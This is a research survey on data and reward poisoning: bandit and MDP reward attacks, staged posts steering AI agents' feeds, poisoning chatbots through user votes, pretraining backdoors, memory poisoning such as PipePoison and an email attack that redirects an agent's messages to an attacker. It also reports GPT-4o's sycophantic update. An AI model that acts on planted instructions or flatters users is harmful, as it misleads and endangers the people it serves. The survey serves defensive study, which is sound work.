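In both papers rewards could take any value, but a click is either 0 or 1. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, showed that the attacker can then succeed by reporting 0 whenever the algorithm chooses anything but the target. The amount of false data needed still grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, though it increases steeply if the target's average reward is close to 0. They also proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less false data. UCB keeps trying every option a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the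 round number, whatever rewards it receives, so a smaller amount of false data cannot outweigh the honest results.

Some bandit algorithms don't assume that payoffs stay the same over time, and their guarantees hold even if an opponent sets the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) found that attackers can steer these algorithms too. The guarantees apply to the rewards the algorithm receives, so they are of little use when those rewards differ from the real ones.

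However, the amount of manipulation needed grows logarithmically with time only if the attacker can alter rewards that other people generate, and someone with fake accounts can only add clicks. In the headline example, suppose fake accounts always click on the weaker headline and never on the better one. The weaker headline takes the lead once fake accounts make up about 1% of visits. They have to keep up that share for as long as the attack lasts, so an outsider needs about 10,000 fake visits in every million, and the total grows in proportion to time.

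### When poisoning rewards is cheap and when it is not

In a bandit problem, a choice earns a reward and has no further consequences. In a Markov decision process, each action also affects which situation, or state, comes next. For example, a robot that takes a bad step may fall over and earn nothing for some time. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the learner looks for the policy that earns the most in the long run.

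*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when an attacker can make a learner follow a chosen policy in almost every episode while the total change to the rewards becomes a vanishing fraction of the number of episodes. The result applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the chances of moving to each next state also depend linearly on them.

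The attack is possible if and only if some alternative set of reward weights, within a size limit, meets two conditions:

- In every state that the attacker's policy visits, the action it prescribes must be strictly better than all others, counting later rewards.
- The rewards for those prescribed actions must be the same as the real ones.

The second condition relies on the same idea as the bandit attack. If the rewards on the attacker's preferred path already suit the attacker, the attacker doesn't need to change any while the learner stays on it. One can check a particular case by calculating the largest margin by which the prescribed actions can beat the alternatives. If the margin is positive, the attack is possible.

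Some environments resist reward poisoning because their features tie the rewards of different actions together. Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B, and each action's reward is a weight multiplied by a single feature, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If the weight is 0.8, the rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An attacker who wants the learner to choose B must leave B's reward at 0.4 or falsify it in nearly every round. Leaving it at 0.4 fixes the weight at 0.8, so A still has the higher reward. If A and B had separate features, the attacker could lower A's weight without changing B's.

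Later rewards can create a second obstacle. An action the attacker wants to discourage may lead to a valuable state that the attacker's own policy sometimes visits. The attacker must leave the rewards on the preferred path from that state unchanged, so it can only penalise the step that leads there, and the size limit may not allow a large enough penalty.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks: a car climbing a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. In the robot task, the attacker's goal was to make the robot run backwards. Because none of the tasks is naturally linear, the researchers used a neural network to learn approximate linear features. For each task they collected 100 sets of features that were vulnerable according to the theory and 100 that were resistant. The learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97–100% of the vulnerable cases.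 The attack failed in 88–93% of the resistant cases, so predictions of resistance were useful but less reliable than predictions of vulnerability.

The same task could fall into either class depending on the features the network learned, so the pendulum task itself can't be called safe or unsafe. The result is also a poor basis for choosing features as a defence, because features that tie rewards together more tightly may describe the real task less well.

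An attacker who has to learn the environment during the attack must tamper more than one who already knows it. Under several further assumptions, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues bound the total amount of tampering at roughly the number of episodes to the power of three-quarters. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for 10,000 episodes and about 32,000 for a million.

### Staged posts that steer AI agents

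People have begun to let AI agents run their social media accounts, which gives attackers another source of clicks to manipulate. When an agent likes a post, the recommender treats the like as a sign of the account owner's interests. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied whether an attacker could use an agent's likes to lead its feed away from those interests step by step.

The recommender they attacked comes from OASIS, a simulator of social networks. It turns the user's profile and each post into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, with 1 as the maximum. It then scores each post as follows:

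score = similarity to the profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts)

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a poisoned one has 0.70. Before the agent has liked anything, the ordinary post ranks higher. If the agent has already liked five poisoned posts, with a similarity of 0.95 to the new poisoned post and 0.60 to the ordinary one, the new poisoned post scores 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37 and the ordinary one scores 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28, so the poisoned post ranks first.

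The attacker prepares posts in stages. Those in the first stage match the profile closely, and each later stage matches it a little less while staying close to the stage before. Likes for one stage raise the scores of the next. The number of stages is limited because similarity to the profile still counts. Under Xing and colleagues' assumptions, if the weakest ordinary post on the shortlist has a similarity of 0.80, a poisoned post needs at least 0.59.

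They tested this with 50 user profiles and 2,000 ordinary posts. For each user, they added 200 poisoned posts at the start, 40 for each of five stages. The attacker knew the user's profile but did not react to what the agent did. In each of 400 rounds, the recommender shortlisted 100 posts and showed the agent ten of them at random. They used six language models in turn as the agent.

Posts from the last stage took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to fill half of the feed, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 poisoned posts reached the shortlist even though they were not similar enough to the profile to earn a place, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these. The posts did not have to be especially appealing, since DeepSeek V4 Pro liked about 12–13% of the poisoned posts and 12% of the ordinary ones. Xing and colleagues also reported that poisoned posts took up much of the feed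 when OpenClaw, a widely available personal agent, did the browsing.

Later stages appeared sooner when the researchers gave past likes more weight, which is fairly good evidence for the feedback loop. The evidence that a staged chain is needed is weaker. When they used only posts from the last stage, 40 of the 50 users still saw some of them, apparently because liking similar ordinary posts was enough to make them appear. Adding stages raised the number to all 50.

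A real platform would also be a harder target. The poisoned posts made up 9% of all available posts, and the simulation left out other users' reactions and the age of posts. The recommender stopped showing a post once the agent liked it, and no new ones arrived, so the supply of closely matching ordinary posts shrank. The study measured what the agents saw and liked, but did not test whether the posts could make them do anything harmful.

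### Algorithms that tolerate or check false rewards

Several bandit algorithms offer some protection against these attacks, with guarantees that weaken gradually as the attacker's total alteration, *C*, increases. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) presented an early example, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on it with BARBAR, which does not require *C* as an input.

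BARBAR works in stages and chooses options at random, with lower probabilities for those that looked worse in the previous stage. It never drops an option, and it bases each estimate only on rewards from the current stage. An option that an attacker has made look bad can therefore recover.

BARBAR's guarantee is consistent with Liu and Shroff's result because the two assume different attackers. BARBAR's attacker must commit to an alteration before seeing which option the algorithm chooses, so it can't wait for the rare rounds in which the algorithm tries a rival. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) covers an attacker who does see the choice, but with higher regret even when nobody attacks.

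Rangi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which the system checks some rewards to learn their true values. Their Secure-ETC algorithm checks every reward while it looks for the best option, then commits to that option and ignores all later rewards, so an attacker cannot change the outcome by altering rewards. Their other main proposal, Secure-BARBAR, has a fixed limit of *B* checks and uses the checked rewards to limit how far the unchecked ones can move its estimates.

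The table gives each method's regret over *T* rounds, ignoring constants and minor factors.

| Method | What the attacker can do | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| BARBAR | Commits before the choice | C + (log T)² |
| 2020 algorithm, *C* known | Sees the choice | √T + C log T |
| 2020 algorithm, *C* unknown | Sees the choice | √T + C log T + C² |
| Secure-ETC | Anything, except alter checked rewards | log T, with about log T checks |
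| Secure-BARBAR | Commits before the choice | The smaller of C and T/√B |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000. If the attacker's total alteration, *C*, also reaches 1,000 and the algorithm isn't given this total, *C*² is a million. That equals the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 10,000 checks, Secure-BARBAR keeps regret to around 10,000 however large *C* becomes.

Secure-ETC has the most impressive guarantee, but the figure of "about log T checks" leaves out a factor that is large when the options' payoffs are nearly equal. The number of checks is proportional to log T divided by the square of the gap between the payoffs. Over a million rounds, that comes to about 1,400 checks for a gap of 0.1, but about 138,000 for a gap of 0.01, such as between headlines with click rates of 6% and 5%. Rangi and colleagues proved that if the attacker can make unlimited alterations,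 a system cannot avoid this problem by capping its checks at a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as the rounds increase.

Rangi and colleagues suggest using a secure connection or an audit as the check. A secure connection stops someone from altering a click on its way to the algorithm, but it doesn't stop clicks from fake accounts. To catch those, an auditor would have to establish whether a real person clicked and meant it. Ratings of chatbot answers are even harder to audit because honest people disagree about which answer is better.

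## Poisoning language models through user feedback

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and their developers can use the votes to train the next version. Anyone with an account can vote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could teach small models false statements and insecure coding habits under favourable conditions, although the effects were far weaker on some tests than on others.

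### From a vote to a change in the model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning usually comes last and makes the model more likely to give answers people like. A developer can train a reward model on people's preferences and use it for reinforcement learning, or train the language model on the preferences directly.

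Hillel and colleagues used two direct methods. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single votes, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Both compare the model with a frozen copy from before the tuning. For each answer they calculate

r = log(probability of the answer now / probability before tuning)

If the answer has become more likely, *r* is positive. KTO's loss for an upvoted answer is

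1 − σ(β × (r − z))

Here σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a small constant, and *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall. For a downvoted answer, the sign inside the brackets flips. If the probability of an upvoted answer doubles, *r* rises from 0 to 0.69. With β at 0.1 and *z* at 0, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.48, so training pushes the model in that direction.

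DPO's loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × (r of the better answer − r of the worse answer))

The loss depends only on how likely the better answer is relative to the worse one. If training halves the probability of the better answer and quarters that of the worse one, the loss falls even though the model has become less likely to write either. A model can therefore learn which answer people prefer without becoming likely to produce it.

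### Why votes seemed safe

Developers had several reasons to think that votes carried little risk. The most obvious was that a popular service has so many voters that one person's votes should have little effect, just as a small share of the inputs barely moved the average in the earlier example.

Users also cannot write the answers they vote on, so, as with Cursor's Tab, they can only reward outputs that the model produces. Most earlier studies of preference poisoning instead gave the attacker control of both the question and the answer.

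Many researchers thought preference tuning would change a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse requests, but not its knowledge. If so, a hostile voter could at worst make a chatbot ruder or more long-winded. *RankPoison*, an earlier attack summarised in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), is consistent with this view. A hostile annotator flipped preference labels and made the model's answers noticeably longer.

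Hillel and colleagues first tested the last assumption, that preference tuning can teach a model new claims. They put false statements directly into the training data, marked as good answers, which a user cannot do. Poisoned examples made up 10% of a set of 2,000. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%. The assumption clearly held, so any protection has to come from the limits on what users can do.

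### Getting the model to say it first

An attacker who cannot write a model's answers can still prompt the model to give the answer they want. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the attacker gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to pick one at random. When the model gives the false statement, the attacker upvotes the response. Because the model produced the response itself, the attacker has used the service as intended.

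The random choice matters because a vote teaches most when the model could easily have answered differently. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability *p*. An upvote then moves the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, because an answer that is already certain can't become more likely. But the attacker can cast that vote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability *p*. The average effect of each attempt is therefore proportional to

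p × (1 − p)

This is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. It is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, so each attempt is about 25 times as effective with a fair coin toss.

Models produce the false statement often enough for the attack to work. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. At those rates, an attacker would need roughly 150 to 230 attempts to collect 100 upvotes. Hillel and colleagues tested only how often GPT-5 gave the statement, and did not try to poison it.

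Nobody else will ask the model to toss a coin, so what the model learns from this odd request must also affect its answer to an ordinary question. In one version of the attack, the attacker adds the ordinary question to the end of the prompt so that the model learns to connect it with the rewarded statement.

### What the votes changed

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. The researchers tried to teach the model about invented animals such as the "wag" and false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. They also tried to make it write Python code that switches off the check that a program is connected to the genuine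 website, which lets an eavesdropper read or change the data.

| What the votes favoured | Training method | Poisoned examples | Test | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51%, or 65% with the ordinary question added |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81% |
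| False financial news | KTO | 100 of 10,100 | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open request | 60% |
| False claims | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |

The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim about an invented animal from 5% to 51%. This is a large change, but with two options, it left the model about as accurate as guessing. The untouched model already chose the false financial headline 34% of the time, which makes that result less impressive than it looks. Even so, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones more than doubled that rate.

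The result for code is the most worrying of these. In response to open programming questions, 60% of the answers contained the flaw. A programmer who pastes in such an answer might never notice, because the flawed line looks harmless and the program still works.

General ability stayed roughly the same in all these tests. A developer who checked only standard benchmarks before releasing the new version would have seen nothing wrong.

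### Recognising a falsehood and repeating it

The multiple-choice tests showed the model the false statement. Open questions such as "What is a wag?" do not, and on these the attack mostly failed. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers about both the invented animals and the financial news. When they used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, 16% of the model's open answers contained false claims. They call that result preliminary, and a real attacker is unlikely to supply half of a service's feedback.

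In the privileged experiment, 200 examples with false statements placed directly in the data produced a 93% rate on open questions. Ten times as many examples did not work when the attack used coin-toss prompts and votes. The rule that users cannot write the answers therefore gives the model's factual claims considerable protection. The model seems to have learned that the false statement is the right reply when it is asked to pick one of two sentences, which affects its answers on multiple-choice tests but hardly any others.

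Some of the multiple-choice success may also come from familiarity. The configuration that Hillel and colleagues published uses one file of invented facts for both training and testing, so the model may sometimes have chosen a sentence it had already been rewarded for in training.

Insecure code probably did better because the model already knew how to write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting the balance between two existing behaviours is easier than introducing a new concept. If they are right, the behaviours most at risk are those a model already shows occasionally, such as writing careless code, and invented facts are harder to plant.

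The attack also worked with DPO, but much less well than with KTO. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable, but the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers with DPO, compared with 51% to 65% with KTO, and in only 5% of open answers with DPO. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but the effect is much smaller either way.

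Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, saw a similar gap with DPO when the attacker could write the answers. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to try to make models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters did so in 30% of its answers to new questions about AI, and a Qwen model with 7 billion in 7%. In the poisoned training pairs, however, the models gave the attacker's answer the higher probability in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases, up from 6.5% and 1.3% before training. The models seldom acted on a preference they had learned almost perfectly, as one would expect of a method that trains only on the difference between two answers.

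The experiments also simplified how user feedback reaches the model. Hillel and colleagues wrote scripts to assemble the poisoned examples from prepared statements, and measured separately how often models would produce such statements. Zephyr often surrounded the desired statement with other text, so real logs would have been messier. The researchers did not test any commercial service, and companies may filter votes in ways that outsiders cannot see. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment directly.

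### Votes that pass through a reward model

KTO and DPO train the language model directly on people's preferences. If a developer trains a reward model first, the attacker's votes have to change the reward model's scores, and those scores then have to change the language model. Sanderson and colleagues compared the two approaches in the experiments on poisoning successive stages described earlier. When they poisoned 2% of the preference pairs in DPO, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on their smallest model. When they used the same kind of pairs to train a reward model instead, poisoning even 5% had almost no effect on its own.

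Older work by Rando and Tramèr found a similar threshold. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that work, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked on every harmful request. That goal was demanding, and a narrower one might require less poisoned data.

An attack also depends on what the attacker can change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes an attacker who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but cannot add comparisons. A label cannot be partly flipped, and the effect of each flip on the final model is hard to predict. A chatbot user has more freedom in one respect, because they can choose the question and ask it as often as the service allows.

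### Number or share

If the harm from poisoning depends on the proportion of bad votes, 200 among a developer's ten million are negligible, but if it depends on their absolute number, the other votes offer little protection.

Hillel and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data. They suggest that poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions and so fail to cancel the attack. This is consistent with the averaging example, where only the share counts, if the share is measured among examples on the attacker's topic. In the averaging example, every honest input affects the same parameter as the attacker's. UltraFeedback covers general questions, and probably few of its examples concern sudden falls in the S&P 500, so adding 10,000 of them does little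 to reduce the attacker's share of the examples on that topic. Hillel and colleagues did not test what would happen if thousands of honest users also voted on answers about the stock market.

#### Evidence from pretraining

The strongest case for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from a different stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal practice. The poisoned documents contained a cue followed by gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after seeing the cue and otherwise behaved normally.

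The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so a share more than 20 times smaller was still enough to poison the largest models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

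A backdoor is close to ideal for an attacker who wants to avoid dilution, because the cue appears only in the attacker's documents. The attacker therefore supplies all the evidence about what should follow the cue, however much other text the model is trained on. A false claim about a well-known company can be diluted, because honest sources write about the company too.

Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data in supervised fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a cue, and raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. However, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions, while the clean examples closest to the poison, harmful requests with refusals, always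 equalled the poisoned ones in number. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but weaker evidence about related data. Neither experiment used votes or preference pairs.

#### Why 250 is not a universal figure

Later work shows that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more useful backdoor, which would make a coding agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and then put them through the usual later training stages with clean data. In a model with 4 billion parameters, about 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, gave a success rate of only 1.4%, even though one success in 32 attempts at a task was enough to count. A share 200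 times larger gave 20.0%. These figures come from single training runs, and a share in between gave only 0.8%, so the shape of the trend is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded much more often with another cue, a type of file path that could appear in the user's own request. With that cue, poisoning 0.1% of the text gave a success rate of 92.7%. The rate also rose with model size for every combination of cue and document style they tried. This supports Souly and colleagues' warning that larger models are not automatically safer, but not the idea that a few hundred documents are enough for any purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise points out that triggering gibberish with 250 documents does not prove that 250 could teach a leading model to steal data in a complicated way.

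The wording of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *PoisonForge* (2026), every attack used ten poisoned examples to make models mention a chosen name or other term. Across 12 models, the attacks succeeded an average of 26.0% of the time when each example contained the term once and 57.7% when each contained it five times.

#### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues took a model that always answered in German and had it write lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. They trained another copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, and the model gave German answers to 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael. It still gave English answers to questions with other names.

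Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The model cannot tell whether the hidden trait goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers, and training tends to attach it to the task. Clean lists without the name show that the task isn't the cause. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for the strength of the learned behaviour:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

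Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants represent how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task (*a*) and to the name (*c*). Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity (*q*) | Strength (*L*) |
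|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

The formula includes the number of poisoned examples and the number of *relevant* clean ones, but not the poisoning rate. It also reproduces the need for a minimum amount of poison, about 500 lists in the experiment. But it omits some things that matter in practice. For instance, a Gemma model learned the German habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data, which the formula cannot explain.

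These experiments undermine the assumption that more clean data can only help. However, they used supervised fine-tuning with a cue, so they do not show that honest votes would strengthen a vote-based attack.

#### What this means for votes

There is less evidence on preference data itself, and it is harder to interpret. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* also summarises PoisonBench, a set of tests that showed a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and the effect on the model. Sanderson and colleagues report shares too. But in a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples rises with their share, so such results do not separate their effects. Hillel and colleagues varied the two separately, but their clearest results come from multiple-choice questions about financial news.

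Even if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples in the training set rather than their share, the attacker's share of all votes can matter when a service trains on only a sample of them. Suppose a company receives ten million votes and trains on a random 10,000. An attacker who needs 100 poisoned examples in the training set has to cast about 100,000 votes, because only one vote in 1,000 is selected. If the company trains on every vote, 100 are enough. Limiting the votes each account may cast would make the attack harder in both cases.

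The overall poisoning rate is as poor a guide for developers here as it was for the malware classifiers. A better guide is the share of votes on a given subject that comes from a small number of people. An attacker who picks an obscure software library or an invented animal may face no honest votes.

### What honest votes did to GPT-4o

The best evidence that user votes can shift a widely used model comes from an episode with no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

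OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what probably made the update sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

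OpenAI's explanation does not isolate the effect of user votes on GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not compare versions with and without the new vote signal. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes votes as one of the signals the company uses to shape its models, and says that this update relied too heavily on short-term feedback. It is reasonable to conclude that votes contributed to the sycophancy, but by an unknown amount.

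The episode also does not show that a few hostile accounts could do the same. Many users like being agreed with, so adding more users does not dilute that preference. An attacker would have to produce a comparable effect with far fewer votes, or try to change something much narrower than the model's whole personality.

The failure of OpenAI's checks is more directly relevant to poisoning. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Such trials use the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one measure, so the trial could share the bias of the training signal it was supposed to check. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds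 for stopping a release even if the numbers look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Honest votes can also mislead a model if someone manipulates who judges which answers. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, where an organiser assigns chatbot answers to volunteers. The organiser uses each person's past judgments to send answers to the people most likely to call them unsafe. Everyone judges truthfully and does the same amount of work. In one simulated test, the share of new answers that the resulting model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In three others, it rose by between 5 and 9 percentage points, and one of those rises could have been due to chance. Ordinary users don't control who votes on what, so the risk comes from inside the organisation, and checks that look only for dishonest votes would miss it.

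The coin-toss attack requires behaviour learned in one setting to spread to others, and a later episode at OpenAI suggests that this can happen. Its models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes. However, the episode involved no votes or attackers, and a habit of style may spread more easily than a false fact.

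OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that it withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 before it traced the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often.

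## Poisoning an assistant's stored memory and the web pages it draws on

An assistant's stored memory can change during a single session, whereas votes affect a chatbot only once its developer trains on them. One email or web page can leave a false note in the assistant's memory that affects its answers weeks later.

### How an assistant saves and recalls notes

A language model keeps nothing between sessions unless the surrounding software puts earlier information back into its context, the text it works from when it answers. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of saving that information. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model calls a memory tool when it finds something worth keeping. In other systems, such as Mem0, a separate program follows the conversation and decides what to store, often as a summary or a list of facts.

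Assistants also differ in how they retrieve saved memories. ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the context. Mem0 turns the question and the notes into lists of numbers and picks the few notes most similar to the question. In a third design, another model chooses the relevant notes.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep much of their memory in ordinary text files. The software loads some of these files at the start of every session, and the agent can edit them as it learns about a project (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, *Bad Memory*, 2026).

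Outside content gets into memory because the model reads it in the same context as the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page says that the user prefers a certain brand, the model may save this as a fact about the user. A separate memory program can make the same mistake. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and recall more aggressively were easier to exploit.

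The user may never see the poisoning happen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that personal agents such as OpenClaw can check an inbox on a schedule while nobody is watching, and that the files or databases holding their memories do not appear in the chat window.

### Four steps that must all succeed

For the attack to work, the assistant must read the poisoned content, save it, recall it in a later session and act on it. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, are 50%, 80%, 90% and 70%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

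0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.25

Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the attack's chance of success. If the assistant has a 1% chance of reading the page, the attack succeeds about once in 200 attempts. Most experiments start with content that the assistant has already read, so they overstate the danger from an obscure web page. They are more realistic for email, because an assistant that manages an inbox reads whatever arrives.

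In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the later steps in five memory systems. They added poisoned text to one tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for text they optimised against each system.

| Memory system | Poison saved | Recalled in later tasks | Acted on when recalled | Acted on in later tasks |
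|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Graphiti stored the poison every time but was the safest system, because it seldom returned the poison afterwards. In one case the researchers inspected, it had stored the poisoned text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include the attack.

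A memory full of legitimate notes also gives some protection. In a harder test, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues mixed tasks from four areas and first filled each memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. The agents then acted on the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But an attacker may need only one success, and the agent using Memora acted on the poison at least once in 45% of runs.

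### PipePoison

An attacker who improves one step can make another worse. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with four earlier attacks. Rewriting the poisoned text to resemble likely questions, which should help recall, reduced the share of attacks whose message survived saving from 59.4% to 47.3%. Saving also removed some of the wording that helped recall, and the recall rate fell from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the notes that the memory systems made from it.

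Their own attack, PipePoison, improves the whole chain together. The attacker cannot see the victim's assistant, so they build a similar one, fill its memory with harmless notes on the same topic and feed it a draft of the poisoned text. The draft receives scores from 0 to 1 for saving (*w*), recall (*r*) and use (*u*). PipePoison turns these into three losses:

saving loss = 1 − w

recall loss = w × (1 − r)

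use loss = w × r × (1 − u)

It then revises the draft to reduce the largest loss, and repeats. Suppose a draft scores 0.3 for saving and 0 for recall. The losses are 0.7 for saving and 0.3 for recall, so PipePoison works on saving first. An attacker who always worked on the lowest score would start with recall, even though little of the message survives to be recalled. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 73% of the time when the attacker worked on the largest loss, 52% when the attacker worked on the lowest score, and 43% when the attacker knew only whether each complete attempt had worked.

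Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on 12 combinations of four memory systems and three agent frameworks. Each victim's memory held 1,000 harmless notes, including the correct answers. On average, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 73.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier method, MemMorph, and 0.35% without poison. The attacker's message survived being saved to memory in 76.1% of cases, so nearly every attack that passed this step succeeded.

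In these tests, the attacker's practice system had the same components as the victim's. When the victim's models, memory system and agent framework all differed from the practice system's, PipePoison still succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases. Its success depended more on how much other text the agent read. It fell to about 50% when the poisoned text was one of ten items returned by a tool, instead of the usual three.

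### An email attack and tests on commercial assistants

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an earlier attack called GhostWriter. In one scenario, an attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, the agents saved the poison about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

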